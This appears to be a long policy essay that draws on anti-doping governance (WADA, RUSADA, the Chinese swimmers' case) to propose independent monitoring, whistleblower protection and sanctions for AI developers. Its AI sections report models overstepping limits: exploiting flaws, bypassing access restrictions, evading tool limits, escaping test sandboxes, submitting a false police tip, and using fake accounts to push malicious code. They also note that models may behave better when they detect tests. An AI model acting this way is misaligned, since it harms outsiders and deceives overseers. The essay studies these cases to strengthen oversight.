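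The Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which the United States passed in 2020, makes it a crime for anyone except an athlete to conspire in doping at major international competitions, even abroad, with up to ten years in prison. WADA objected to the act's reach outside the United States, partly because insiders might stay silent if talking exposed them to prosecution. That worry is reasonable, since a laboratory director who did today what Rodchenkov did at Sochi could face charges under the act. WADA can offer him a shorter ban from sport, but only a prosecutor can promise not to charge him.

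### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Insiders could fill gaps in what outsiders know about AI companies. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. Early reports said that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation that it did not name.

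OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job", says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

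All three deny misconduct in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI models can still be monitored, says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

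The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and the three cases may be largely unrelated. But when the three former employees published their letter, OpenAI had not publicly identified the rule that any of them broke, so their former colleagues had to guess what they could safely tell an evaluator. Even if every dismissal was justified, the next employee assigned to METR may say less because of them.

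The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI instead signed the November agreement with METR and three other assessors. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. An AI monitor could make this a condition of its contract with a developer. The contract would name the developer's contacts and list what they may share. Before disciplining any of them over those exchanges, the developer would have to give the monitor its reasons.

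### What the law protects

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whom Nolan quotes, says that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation, which would include METR. Bullock thinks the state probably shouldn't protect whistleblowers who go to those outside parties.

SB 53 extends California's protection to dangers that are not illegal, but only if they are catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents,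 so an engineer on another team who noticed an altered log might not qualify. Eligible staff can also report violations of SB 53 itself, such as a breach of the developer's own safety framework, and this option may prove more useful than the catastrophe clause.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects staff, contractors and former employees, who can report directly to a public authority. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, the employer has to show that it had another good reason. People who go public can also be protected, for instance if the authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of the law, and most staff of the leading developers work in the United States.

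Congress has considered broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were pending in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month.

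Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face intrusion to illustrate a gap in legal protection for insiders. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because nothing had yet broken any law or rule.

Employers can also buy silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A law could void such clauses where they would stop someone from reporting a safety concern.

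### How an AI monitor should handle reports

An AI monitor needs a reporting channel that the developer does not run. Stepanova and Stepanov asked where Stepanova could have complained in Russia, when the ministry, the athletics federation, the police, the security service and RUSADA were all involved in the doping cover-up. A company's internal hotline can deal with ordinary problems but is a poor place to accuse senior managers.

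Anonymity will be harder to preserve than in sport, because perhaps only five people have seen a particular log. If the monitor immediately asks for that log, the developer will know to look for the source among those people. The monitor could instead request the same type of record from every developer, for a period that includes the log's date.

A reporting channel is of little use unless the monitor can act on the reports. WADA already had a hotline when the Pound commission reported, but it lacked the staff to investigate. An AI monitor should be able to interview employees, demand records and order the developer to preserve them. It should also decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days, whether to open a case. The Pound commission took almost 11 months, and at the current pace a developer could release about three major models in that time.

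The monitor also shouldn't hand the report back to the organisation it accuses. Russia's sports ministry let RUSADA investigate the allegations against itself, which the WADA Independent Commission called "inexplicable".

Grassley's "substantial and specific" test would suit AI well, since most of the dangers that worry safety staff are not crimes. American law has used the test for government employees for decades, and the courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting. Bullock's reluctance to protect disclosures to private groups is sensible if any group can call itself a safety organisation. A legislature could avoid that problem by listing which monitors qualify. WADA's hotline and agreements with whistleblowers show that a private body can be a recognised place to report.

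#### False and malicious reports

Some reports will be wrong, and a few will come from people with a grudge or an interest in a rival company. The law should protect anyone who reported on reasonable grounds, even if they were mistaken, and penalise only those who knew their report was false. The monitor should treat each report as a reason to look for evidence, and avoid naming anyone publicly until it has found some.

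The Pound commission's handling of a claim by Evgenia Pecherina, a Russian discus thrower, is a good model. She had said that 99% of the national athletics team doped. The commission found too little evidence for that figure but accepted that a team member would know of significant doping around her. It also checked whether the whistleblowers' supporting evidence was authentic.

Rodchenkov is a harder case because the commission had accused him of extortion. That was a reason to check his story carefully, but the story could still be true.

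#### Trade secrets

Developers can object that protected reporting would let employees give away valuable secrets. This concern is real in the OpenAI case, where some of the information was about the architecture of the company's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nolan.

Since 2016, American trade secrets law has given employees immunity for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend this immunity to cover reports to listed AI monitors and reports of serious dangers that are not yet illegal. The monitor's staff would owe the developer the same confidentiality as the developer's own employees do, and would face penalties for leaks.

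An insider often wouldn't need to hand over any secrets. They may only need to tell the monitor which record to look for, so that the monitor can obtain it under its own access rights. That won't work if the developer alters or destroys the record first, as happened in Moscow. The law should therefore also protect an employee who copies what is reasonably necessary to prove the concern. It should not protect one who takes much more than that, such as the model's weights when the concern is an edited test log.

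Sharing material with other developers needs separate rules, even when the purpose is safety, because those developers are competitors. For work like Balesni's, the employer should approve in writing what its staff may share.

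## Review cases that the monitored party has cleared itself

In 2022 and 2023, informants told WADA's investigators that Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned drug and faced no proceedings. The investigators made enquiries and replied, correctly, that WADA knew of the cases and had already dealt with them. China's national agency, CHINADA, had cleared 23 swimmers in June 2021, and WADA had decided not to appeal. The cases became public only in April 2024, when The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported the positive tests, according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*.

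AI developers put their monitors in a similar position. When a model misbehaves, the developer usually investigates first and decides how serious the incident was. Outsiders then have to judge the developer's explanation without having taken part in the investigation.

### Traces in a hotel kitchen

The fullest account of the swimmers' case is the *Investigation Report* (2024), which WADA commissioned from Eric Cottier, a Swiss lawyer who has worked as a judge and a prosecutor.

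The swimmers had competed in Shijiazhuang, in northern China, in early January 2021. Every team except the local club stayed at the same hotel. CHINADA collected 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers. Twenty-eight of the samples, from 23 swimmers, contained trimetazidine, a heart drug that WADA bans at all times. The amounts were tiny, but the rules set no minimum for this drug. The Beijing laboratory froze the samples for 30 days as a precaution against COVID-19 and entered the results in ADAMS, WADA's database, on 14 March.

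CHINADA should then have notified each swimmer, imposed a provisional suspension and left the swimmer to explain the result. Instead, it decided that the results were "abnormal" and looked for an explanation itself, with help from state authorities. More than two months after the competition, they took 910 samples at the hotel and found traces of trimetazidine on carts for seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. They found none in the food and identified no staff member who took the drug. CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and so had committed no violation. Several swam at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals.

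Contamination is probably the better explanation, though nobody has found its source. Cottier asked a Paris professor of pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and clears drugs, to review the results. The professor ruled out an effective dose during the competition but not a course of the drug that ended 5 to 11 days earlier, and he thought the science supported neither explanation over the other. The circumstances are stronger evidence for contamination, because the swimmers came from seven clubs. One swimmer tested negative on 22 December and later tested positive on all three days. If that swimmer had doped, they would have had to start the drug right after the December test and stop within about five days. Cottier called this "just about possible" for one person, but it is much harder to believe of 23.

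### How WADA decided not to appeal

WADA's staff did almost nothing about the case until CHINADA's final decision arrived on 15 June. An update in April had made clear that CHINADA was not following the normal procedure. The update passed between three departments, and Cottier suspected that each expected another to speak up if something needed doing. CHINADA also sent a draft decision and a reminder, and got no reply to either. WADA says it never comments on drafts, because an agency could later use the comments against it in an appeal. The policy is sensible, but WADA could have told CHINADA about it.

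WADA then had seven weeks to appeal. Its science director, Olivier Rabin, first thought he would need two or three outside experts, but he made the calculations himself after the drug's manufacturer supplied data. He estimated that the swimmers must have swallowed "a few micrograms", which struck him as a lot for contamination. A colleague also found the explanation hard to believe, but neither could disprove it, and an outside law firm advised that an appeal had little chance of success. WADA closed the case by email on 31 July.

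CHINADA in effect reversed the burden of proof when it cleared the swimmers. Under strict liability, an athlete has to show that contamination is more likely than the alternatives. WADA's scientists accepted contamination because they could not exclude it, which is a far easier test to pass. Cottier's legal expert stressed that the burden of proof was on the swimmers. Cottier himself thought that WADA would still have needed evidence for a rival explanation at least as plausible as CHINADA's, and that it had almost no chance of winning an appeal.

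WADA also argued that winning an appeal would have achieved little. It would have asked CAS only for a finding of a no-fault violation, and the swimmers would have lost only their results at one national competition. But such a finding would probably have become public, and then WADA would not have faced accusations of a cover-up three years later.

### WADA's two questions

WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, approached Cottier on 23 April 2024. Niggli had a small part in the events. The day after CHINADA's decision, he had spoken by phone to China's deputy sports minister. The deputy minister, who sat on WADA's board, raised the swimmers' case on the call. After seeing documents, Cottier accepted that the purpose of the call was to discuss the Beijing laboratory. Even so, officials should not recruit an investigator who may have to examine their conduct.

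WADA asked Cottier whether there was any sign of bias towards China, undue interference or other impropriety in its review, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. It did not ask whether the swimmers had doped, and Cottier deliberately left that question unanswered because he thought only CAS could answer it.

Cottier's check on the documents is worth copying. WADA had extracted them from its own systems with a short list of keywords, and its general counsel, Ross Wenzel, had sorted the emails. In 2021 Wenzel had worked for the law firm that advised against an appeal and had helped it review the file. Cottier therefore had forensic experts from the University of Lausanne search WADA's systems with their own keywords. They found some additional documents but nothing that changed the account, and Cottier concluded that the file was complete.

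He was less thorough in seeking new evidence. He put questions to WADA's departments but held no formal interviews with the staff who had handled the case. He learned that the Beijing laboratory still had the urine samples and could send them abroad, but he decided against a retest because nobody had alleged that the laboratory had made a mistake or falsified anything.

Cottier found no sign of favouritism or interference, and he judged the decision not to appeal reasonable. Part of his evidence was that WADA had treated other group cases the same way. In 2011, for example, 109 footballers at a youth World Cup in Mexico tested positive for clenbuterol, and WADA did not appeal when football's authorities took no action. This precedent is good evidence against special treatment for China, but weaker support for the hotel explanation, because farmers in some countries are known to give clenbuterol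 to cattle, whereas nobody had ever reported a group contaminated with trimetazidine.

Cottier's criticisms were nevertheless severe. CHINADA had ignored fundamental rules on notification, hearings and suspension, and he found it "curious" that WADA never objected. WADA's records of its own review were overlapping email chains, with no minutes, numbering or summary, and Cottier wrote that one might as well speak of "the non-existence of the file". The file contained no formal decision with reasons, and WADA had not told anyone, even CHINADA, that it would not appeal. In his *Summary Report* in July, Cottier (2024) promised recommendations, but in August he offered only remarks because, he said, he had not become an expert in three months.

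### Objections and reforms

Tygart, the US Anti-Doping Agency's chief executive, complained in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report* that WADA had confined Cottier to "two surface questions". He pointed out that WADA's investigators had played no part in the 2021 review, and called for a new investigation, with neutral outsiders choosing its scope and investigator. Niggli replied that Cottier had found no bias and had judged the decision reasonable, but accepted that WADA and others had lessons to learn.

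Tygart is right about the scope. WADA could have acted reasonably on the file it had even if every swimmer had doped. A new investigation could still retest the urine, but the kitchen evidence is gone, so the investigation might well end in the same uncertainty. Tygart did welcome one result of the report, a working group of four members of WADA's executive committee, including Rahul Gupta, who was withholding the American dues over the case.

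WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) set out procedures and deadlines based on Cottier's remarks. WADA's lawyers were to keep structured files and write a closing memo for unusual cases. An alarm in ADAMS was to flag any agency that took unusually long to act on a positive test, and high-risk cases were to go to WADA's investigators early. The group's proposals to the team drafting the 2027 Code included a limit of 21 days for telling an athlete about a positive test, and another 10 days for imposing any mandatory suspension. WADA could treat a missed suspension deadline as a decision and appeal it quickly.

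In 2021 the 21 days would have run out on 4 April, more than three months before the Olympics. But the 10 days start only when the agency notifies the athlete, and CHINADA never notified anyone. To address this, the group proposed an Independent Review Expert. An agency that wanted to skip the normal procedure would have to ask the expert for a written opinion, with a copy to WADA, and give written reasons for its own decision.

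The expert would have made CHINADA's choice much harder to overlook. However, the agency could reject the expert's opinion, and the proposal did not require anyone to publish it. The executive committee would receive only a general overview twice a year. An agency could therefore still clear a group of athletes in private, but WADA would have to take notice.

### When a developer investigates its own model

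AI developers have recently published more about their own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted improperly on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and rated the impact as "minimal".

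One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it indicated on the form that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted the tip and two days before Anthropic published its report. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes the police's anger at the delay.

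The police records support Anthropic's rating, since nobody spent time on the tip until Anthropic called. But the website's spam filter stopped the tip, and Anthropic can't take credit for that. On a site with a weaker filter, the same behaviour could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. A severity rating should therefore cover the harm the model could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. Outsiders can't check most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A monitor bound by confidentiality could contact them.

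#### A search that missed an incident

Even an honest investigation can rely on incomplete records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The test environments should have had no internet connection but had been misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of records. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

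Having to prepare a file for an outsider thus exposed the gap before the outsider had started reading. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

This search is much better, but finding four known incidents again is weak evidence that it would miss few others. A search that overlooked half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. A monitor could plant records to measure the miss rate, as it would to check for missing logs. It should also have another company's model, or people, recheck a sample of what Claude dismissed, in case Claude tends to dismiss behaviour it would engage in itself.

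#### Two readings of the same behaviour

A case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why a second investigator helps. The institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, giving it internet access and running it without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

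AISI disclosed the incident in August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate analyses. The two organizations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models were more aware of being tested. If the developer alone had investigated, readers might never have learned of a second explanation.

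The testers could help decide between the two explanations by giving the newer models the same task in settings that range from an obvious test to one that closely resembles real work. If the models behaved less well as the settings became more realistic, awareness of the test would be the more likely explanation.

### When a developer rates its own risk

Developers also clear themselves in advance by publishing estimates of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from eight claims that the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe is low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, but this is no substitute for a review by somebody outside the company.

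METR provided an outside review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

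Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only the company's own report can tell whether the evidence in it supports the conclusion. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. But such reviewers can't discover something that the company overlooked or left out, and WADA had the same difficulty with CHINADA's file.

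METR handled its doubts better than WADA did. It published them about two months after Anthropic's report, while the doubts of WADA's scientists stayed in their emails for three years. METR also gave a reason for its best guess, from which readers can see that the guess will no longer apply once a clearly more capable model appears.

### A procedure for reviewing self-clearance

A monitor of AI developers can't examine every odd thing a model does. WADA receives up to 3,000 positive tests a year, and Cottier accepted that a full file for each would be excessive. The monitor could reserve full reviews for incidents that affected outsiders or involved deception or escape from a test environment. It should also review a random sample of the cases that the developer called minor, since the developer has an interest in calling them that.

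| Question for the reviewer | What to require |
|---|---|
| Who compiled the file? | The names of those who searched and sorted the records, and any part they had in the events |
| Is the file complete? | A search by the monitor itself, and a measured miss rate for the developer's search |
| Which rival explanations did the developer test? | At least one that would embarrass the developer, with the evidence that would support it |
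| What fresh evidence did the monitor gather? | New runs of the model, interviews, and records from the people affected |
| Did everyone meet the deadlines? | Dates for the event, its discovery, the warning to those affected and the decision |
| What did the monitor decide? | A signed and published decision, with reasons and remaining doubts |

The developer should carry the burden of proof throughout. If it shows only that its explanation is possible, the monitor should record the case as unresolved, and the developer should choose safeguards as if the more worrying explanation were true. This is a reasonable precaution to ask of a company, though it would be harsh on a swimmer whose career was at stake.

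Deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident give it a reason not to look for incidents. The rules could therefore require it to scan its logs every week and warn anyone affected within three days of a discovery. The monitor might then receive the case file within two weeks and publish a decision a month later.

#### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's staff would have compiled the file on the false tip, so the reviewer would first ask whether any of them had designed the task that led to it. The police have their own copy of the form, so the reviewer could easily check its text and when it was submitted, but would find it harder to establish whether Claude submitted other forms. Since the exercise used randomly selected pages, the reviewer should ask for a list of every page Claude visited and search the logs for anything it sent.

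There are at least three explanations for the tip. Claude may have ignored an instruction not to submit forms, it may never have received one, or it may have thought the site was an imitation. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", by which it means working around a restriction when Claude can't finish a task, and says it is adjusting Claude's training to make this less likely. That adjustment would be the wrong remedy if the task had told Claude to fill in forms on real websites.

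The monitor could find out by building a copy of the police site and running Haiku 4.5 on it several hundred times, with and without a clear instruction not to submit anything. If the model sent a false tip in 40% of runs without the instruction and 1% with it, the task's design would be mostly to blame. If the rate was 40% either way, the model would be at fault, and customers who rely on such instructions would need to know.

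With weekly scans and a three-day limit, Anthropic would have told the police by about 28 July, assuming the scan recognised the problem. The reviewer would therefore want to know how much of the 81 days Anthropic took to notice the tip and how much it then took to contact the police. If most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, it needs better monitoring, whereas a long delay afterwards suggests that the company was waiting until its report was ready.

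On the facts now public, the monitor could confirm that the tip did no known harm and that the police should have heard much sooner. It would have to leave the cause open until it had run the experiment. The monitor should state this in its published decision and give the police the first copy.

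## Impose sanctions that can be enforced

In January 2020, WADA took RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, to the Court of Arbitration for Sport over tampering with the Moscow laboratory's data. The case did not cover the earlier urine swaps at Sochi or the positive tests that the laboratory hid, because WADA had only had the power to penalise signatories since April 2018. Monitors of AI developers have a similar problem, because outside Europe few of the rules that a developer might break carry a penalty large enough to matter to the developer.

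### How WADA came to penalise organisations

Before 2018 WADA could declare a signatory non-compliant, but the IOC, the federations and the event organisers each decided how to respond. At the 2016 Rio Olympics, the athletics and weightlifting federations imposed complete bans on Russia, seven others imposed partial bans and the rest did nothing, according to Brooklyn Law School's *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes*. The IOC was firmer in December 2017, when it suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, admitted Russians to the next Winter Games only as neutrals and demanded $15 million towards the new International Testing Agency.

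The International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories replaced this patchwork. It classes some duties as "critical" and lists the penalties for neglecting them. A review committee recommends penalties and WADA's executive committee proposes them. If the signatory objects, CAS decides. The system depends on the requirement that every other signatory carry out the decision. CAS has no authority over a Russian minister, but it can oblige the IOC and the federations to refuse him accreditation.

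The standard took effect on 1 April 2018, and WADA could not apply it retroactively. In a legal note on the CAS ruling, WADA (2021) said it had no "proper legal basis" to pursue the matter before then. If the Russian authorities had handed over unaltered data in January 2019, RUSADA would probably have faced no penalty under the new rules, even if the data had confirmed the whole scheme.

RUSADA also argued that it had never agreed to the standard. The CAS panel inferred consent from RUSADA's conduct, including its failure to object. WADA has since asked signatories to confirm in writing that they will follow the Code and its standards, which RUSADA took as a sign that its argument was right. An AI monitor can avoid this dispute by having each developer sign the rules and the penalties before monitoring starts.

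### The ruling of December 2020

RUSADA never had access to the laboratory's database, and WADA did not accuse it of taking part in the tampering. The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel still held RUSADA strictly liable. The panel reasoned that if a national agency could avoid liability by blaming its government, the system would be "toothless", because governments willing to corrupt anti-doping could do so without consequences.

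In its published comments on the ruling, RUSADA complained that it was "punished for violating an obligation that in principle it could not fulfill". The complaint has some merit, but RUSADA had not objected when WADA set the condition. WADA also had no other way to put pressure on the Russian government, which is not a signatory.

The panel then considered whether the penalties were proportionate. Under the test it applied, a measure must be capable of achieving its aim, be necessary for it, and serve an interest important enough to justify the burden on those affected. The panel rejected WADA's arguments that the test did not apply or that the Code already accounted for it. It observed that WADA's review committee had issued its 26-page recommendation only four days after receiving the last expert report, which suggested that proportionality might not have been the committee's main concern.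 The panel could reduce the penalties WADA requested but could not increase them.

| | What WADA sought | What the panel ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Two years, from 17 December 2020 |
| Events | Olympics, Paralympics, Youth Olympics, world championships and other major multi-sport events | Olympics, Paralympics and world championships |
| Athletes | Only those who could show that the tampering did not involve them | Anyone not already suspended |
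| Uniforms | No flag, no national colours, no "Russia" | No flag. Colours allowed, and "Russia" if "neutral athlete" is as prominent |
| Officials | A broad ban on government officials and senior Olympic and Paralympic officials | A narrower ban on government officials, who could still attend if the host's head of state invited them |
| Hosting | No hosting or bidding for four years, and no bid for the 2032 Games | No hosting or bidding for two years |
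| Fine | 10% of RUSADA's 2019 income or $100,000, whichever is lower | The same |

WADA's own rules capped the fine at a level too low to matter. By September 2019, WADA had spent 6,000 hours and $1.27 million investigating the data, and the money alone was over 12 times the largest possible fine. The panel made repayment of the $1.27 million a condition of reinstatement.

Critics mostly objected to the shorter ban. Brooklyn Law School's article argues that halving the ban largely destroyed its deterrent value, and quotes Travis Tygart of the US Anti-Doping Agency calling the decision a "catastrophic blow to clean athletes". WADA complained, fairly, that the panel had not fully explained its reasons. The panel listed factors it had considered, such as the shorter standard penalties in WADA's rules, but did not explain how they led to a two-year ban.

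The shorter ban weakened the sanction less than the critics suggest, however. WADA had meant the ban to cover only one Summer and one Winter Games. The pandemic had delayed the Tokyo Olympics to 2021, so a two-year ban still covered both Tokyo and the 2022 Winter Games in Beijing. The sanction lost two years of world championships and, more importantly, the requirement that athletes show they were not implicated.

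Neither side appealed to Switzerland's federal court. WADA's lawyers unanimously advised that an appeal would serve no useful purpose, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA confirms it did not appeal CAS decision*.

### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

Forty-three Russian athletes joined the case to argue that the measures would punish them for what officials had done. Those who gave evidence had clean records. One was Andrei Minakov, an 18-year-old swimmer who would have been a child when the Moscow laboratory was hiding positive tests.

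The panel answered that the measures were not sanctions against the athletes, because a sanction is a response to misconduct by the person who suffers it, and nobody had accused these athletes of misconduct. It added that the European Convention on Human Rights does not specifically ban collective punishment. It also doubted that competing as neutrals would measurably harm the athletes, since Russians had won 17 medals as neutrals at the 2018 Winter Games, compared with 15 under their own flag in 2010.

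The definition is a weak answer, because calling a swimmer's exclusion from the Olympics a condition of entry does not make her any better off. The medal count proves little either, since it compares different teams at different Games. The panel gave a better answer by removing the harshest measure, WADA's proposed requirement that athletes show they were not implicated. The panel thought this might make athletes search the laboratory's data and find nothing useful. WADA had held that data for almost two years and could have passed on evidence against individuals.

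This leniency may have let some cheats compete in Tokyo, and WADA particularly regretted this part of the ruling. WADA had picked out 298 athletes' cases for investigation, and the panel accepted that, because of the deletions, nobody would ever know how many cheats had escaped. But the alternative was to exclude clean athletes because someone else had destroyed the evidence that might have cleared them.

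When a regulator penalises an AI developer, the bystanders who are harmed are mainly its customers. If the regulator blocked a company's models overnight, hospitals and small firms that had built services on them would suffer for a breach they knew nothing about. A milder measure, comparable to making athletes compete as neutrals, would let customers keep the models they already use but stop the developer from releasing new ones. That would still be expensive for a company whose rivals release a major model every few months.

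### Russia's status in December 2026

RUSADA is still non-compliant, four years after the two-year penalties ended. eNCA reports that two unresolved matters prevented its reinstatement. WADA was still reviewing whether RUSADA had met the conditions from the data case, and a September 2022 audit had found a problem with Russian sports law. RUSADA disputed the audit's finding, so that case also went to CAS.

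In June 2026 Vladimir Putin signed amendments to bring Russian law into line with the Code, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. In August Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said that the CAS case was ending in a settlement and that RUSADA could be reinstated in the autumn. He also said Russia was ready to pay the WADA dues it had stopped paying, Vesti reported (Balakirev 2026). But in September the head of RUSADA said that WADA's experts were unwilling to come to Russia for an audit because of safety concerns (Lenta.ru). On 6 November WADA confirmed that RUSADA remained non-compliant, according to *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?* (Teige 2026). Later that month WADA's president, Witold Bańka, told Reuters that trust in the agency was still very limited, Izvestia reported.

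Russian athletes have largely returned to international competition. They took part in 1,673 events in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 1,148 in 2025, according to figures from Degtyarev in Xinhua's *Putin says Russia to pursue interests in international sports* (2026). Most of the recent restrictions on them had nothing to do with doping. The IOC recommended excluding Russians in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and provisionally lifted its ban on the Russian Olympic Committee in July 2026. Russians had already won eight gold medals at that year's Winter Paralympics, according to Garvey's *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC’s Provisional Ban Lift?* (2026).

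The doping penalties overlapped with the war, so it is hard to tell what they achieved by themselves. Russia eventually changed its law, which suggests that it values reinstatement. But the change took almost four years, and the non-compliant label puts little pressure on Russia now that its athletes can compete anyway.

### When a penalty deters

Someone who weighs costs and benefits will obey a rule if the chance of being caught and punished, *p*, multiplied by the loss, *L*, is greater than the gain from breaking it, *G*:

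*p* × *L* > *G*

If the chance is 30%, the loss has to be more than 3.3 times the gain. Delay weakens the penalty, because the offender has the gain now and pays later. If the offender discounts future money at a rate *r* per year and the penalty comes *t* years after the gain, the condition becomes

*p* × *L* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ > *G*

Sport has often been very slow to impose sanctions. On 27 November 2026, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* announced penalties for four Russians based on data from the Moscow laboratory, which WADA had suspended 11 years earlier.

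According to these formulas, a large enough penalty can deter violations however small the chance of being caught. The 30% threshold for the perceived risk of punishment that Lauritzen and Solheim cite casts doubt on that. Companies may weigh risks more rationally than athletes do. But if their managers also dismiss small risks, doubling a fine they don't expect to pay will change their behavior very little.

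#### A fine of 3% of turnover

The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The other figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, so the largest fine is $600 million. If it skips a safeguard, it can release a model three months early and make an extra $300 million in profit. It discounts future money at 15% a year. The regulator could also keep the developer's new models off the European market for six months, which would cost it $1 billion in profit.

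| Penalty the developer expects | Expected loss | Does it exceed the $300 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The full fine, with a 20% chance | $120 million | No |
| The full fine, with a 50% chance | $300 million | It only matches it |
| The full fine, with a 50% chance, two years later | $227 million | No |
| The fine and the market restriction, with a 20% chance | $320 million | Yes, barely |
| The same, but the regulator dares to restrict the market in only one case in ten | $140 million | No |

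The largest fine that European law allows may thus fail to deter even a developer that sees a 50% chance of paying it. If the regulator could also take back the $300 million gain, the break-even chance of being punished would fall to 33%. Sports bodies routinely take back gains by disqualifying results.

Monitors can probably raise the chance of being caught more easily than legislators can raise the fine. Because there are so few developers, a monitor can keep staff at each one, hold fingerprints of its logs and take reports from its employees. A chance of detection well above 50% seems achievable for breaches that leave traces in those logs, but it will be much lower when the breach is a failure to run a required test.

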